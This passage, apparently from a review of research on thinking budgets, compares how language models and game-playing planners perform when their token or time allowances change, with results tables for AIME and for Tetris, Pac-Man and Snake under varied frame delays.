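| Original | yes | 192,000 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 32,000-token cap | yes | 192,000 | 60.2 |
| Trained to continue from summaries | yes | 192,000 | 66.3 |

The procedure improved the score more than the training did. It raised the original model's score by 17 points before any training, and training with summaries added another 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning, combined with the same procedure, came within about 6 points of the best result. The specialised reasoning model still scored higher on AIME 2025, at 81.3% against 74.9%.

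Both models solved new problems with the extra time. On a set of problems that the original model had failed in all 256 ordinary attempts, the trained model solved nearly 35% at least once in 16 runs of up to 256,000 tokens each. The original model solved 20% with the same procedure.

Each turn still has to be long enough to make useful progress. Cutting the original model's turns from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 did not change accuracy, although a fifth of the turns then ended unfinished. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half ended unfinished and accuracy dropped, because the summaries contained too little progress to build on.

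Summaries let the model repeat the same reasoning process, much as a regular gait let Pardo's Hopper keep going far beyond the length of its training episodes. But the surrounding software sets the number of turns, so the model never has to judge whether it has thought enough overall. The experiment shows that a model can use a far larger budget, but not whether it could learn when to stop.

### Changes without notice

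In the experiments with fixed caps, the models received no signal that their allowance had grown. Muppidi and colleagues tested a partly hidden change. For each of three games, they trained four planners, one for each fixed delay of one to four frames before a chosen move took effect. They then tested every planner at every delay. The search simulates the delay being tested, but the network that guides the search was trained with only one.

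Each table cell gives the best planner's training delay and return. If a different planner was trained at the test delay, its return follows in brackets.

| Game | Tested at 1 frame | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 3 frames: 72.2 (61.8) | 1 frame: 85.0 (11.4) | 1 frame: 73.2 (15.2) | 1 frame: 69.0 (18.8) |
| Pac-Man | 1 frame: 3,235 | 4 frames: 1,161 (631) | 1 frame: 2,579 (1,111) | 1 frame: 1,869 (1,132) |
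| Snake | 3 frames: 2.42 (0.77) | 3 frames: 0.80 (0.56) | 3 frames: 1.13 | 3 frames: 0.49 (0.07) |

Training at the delay used in testing gave the best result in only 2 of 12 cases. Muppidi and colleagues suggest that a short delay makes it easier to learn which move caused which result. A stronger network also plays better reflex moves while the search runs. In Tetris and Pac-Man, what the network learned at a one-frame delay apparently helped more than familiarity with the test delay.

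The figures are too rough to support much more than that. Each is the best return a single trained planner achieved over several search sizes, and no training runs were repeated to show the spread. The Tetris planner trained at one frame scored higher with a two-frame delay than with a one-frame delay. The score of the Pac-Man planner trained at one frame fell from 3,235 to 925 and then rose to 2,579 as the delay grew. The Snake scores are far below the 15 or so that the finished gate reached in that game, and the paper doesn't explain why. None of these planners chose its own delay, so the experiment tests how well they played under a new delay but doesn't test decisions about when to think.

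The tests on separate chips come closer to an unannounced change in thinking time. The gate's input doesn't include the frame rate, so a faster game reduces the real time available for each search without any signal to the gate. Using the same number of frames for thinking worked only when the hardware was fast enough to finish the searches in that time. On the slowest chip, Tetris searches missed 0.05% of their deadlines at 8 frames per second and 50.7% at 12. On the fastest chip, they missed almost none at either speed.

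In Bogacz's and Kira's experiments, people adjusted when the time pressure changed partway through, and in Kira's, some of the extra haste remained after the hidden deadlines ended. These people kept learning throughout, while the tests on AI models used networks that could no longer change. The human results therefore show how quickly people adjust but don't isolate what carried over from the old limit.

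### What helps a policy carry over

A visible budget helps only if training gave the agent an incentive to use it. In an experiment in *Budget Internalization*, the training prompt always stated, correctly, that the model had 4,000 tokens. In the test, the model actually had 64,000. When the prompt still stated 4,000, the model wrote 2,500 tokens on average and scored 38.3% on AIME. Without the statement, it wrote 5,600 and scored 52.2%, well below the original model's 76.1%. The original model was largely unaffected by the statement and wrote 23,400 tokens. Some of the trained model's brevity therefore depended on the statement, but much of it had become a general habit.

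A policy trained on varying budgets that it can't see learns to be cautious. Suppose the deadline for the hard repair is equally likely to be 8 or 34 ticks. A technician who can't tell which does best by diagnosing for four ticks every time, and succeeds 53.0% of the time. Planning to diagnose for 30 ticks would succeed only 49.7% of the time, because half the customers would have left by then. A technician who can see the deadline succeeds 76.2% of the time on average.

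L1, BudgetThinker and the gate all had visible, varied budgets, and the first two were also rewarded for staying close to the requested length. The experiments therefore can't show how much each feature contributed. But Wen and colleagues found that a version of BudgetThinker without regular reminders of the remaining budget was less accurate, so the reminders seem to help.

Neither feature gives an agent anything useful to do with extra time. In AgentTime, GPT-6 Astra worked much longer when asked to, but its score stayed the same on most tasks. The Llama model that couldn't check its multiplications also gained almost nothing from more tokens. Xue and colleagues' results on unfamiliar problems suggest that training budgets can also affect which skills form.

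Whether a policy works under a new budget also seems to depend on the cue the agent uses for stopping. A model that stops when a check succeeds can follow the same rule with 4,000 tokens or 400,000, unlike a model that has learned to stop at about 4,000 tokens or, presumably, Manneschi's agent with its two-second limit. But if a model that relies on checks can't solve a problem, no check ever succeeds, and it would use the whole budget unless it could also judge when further attempts were no longer worth the time.
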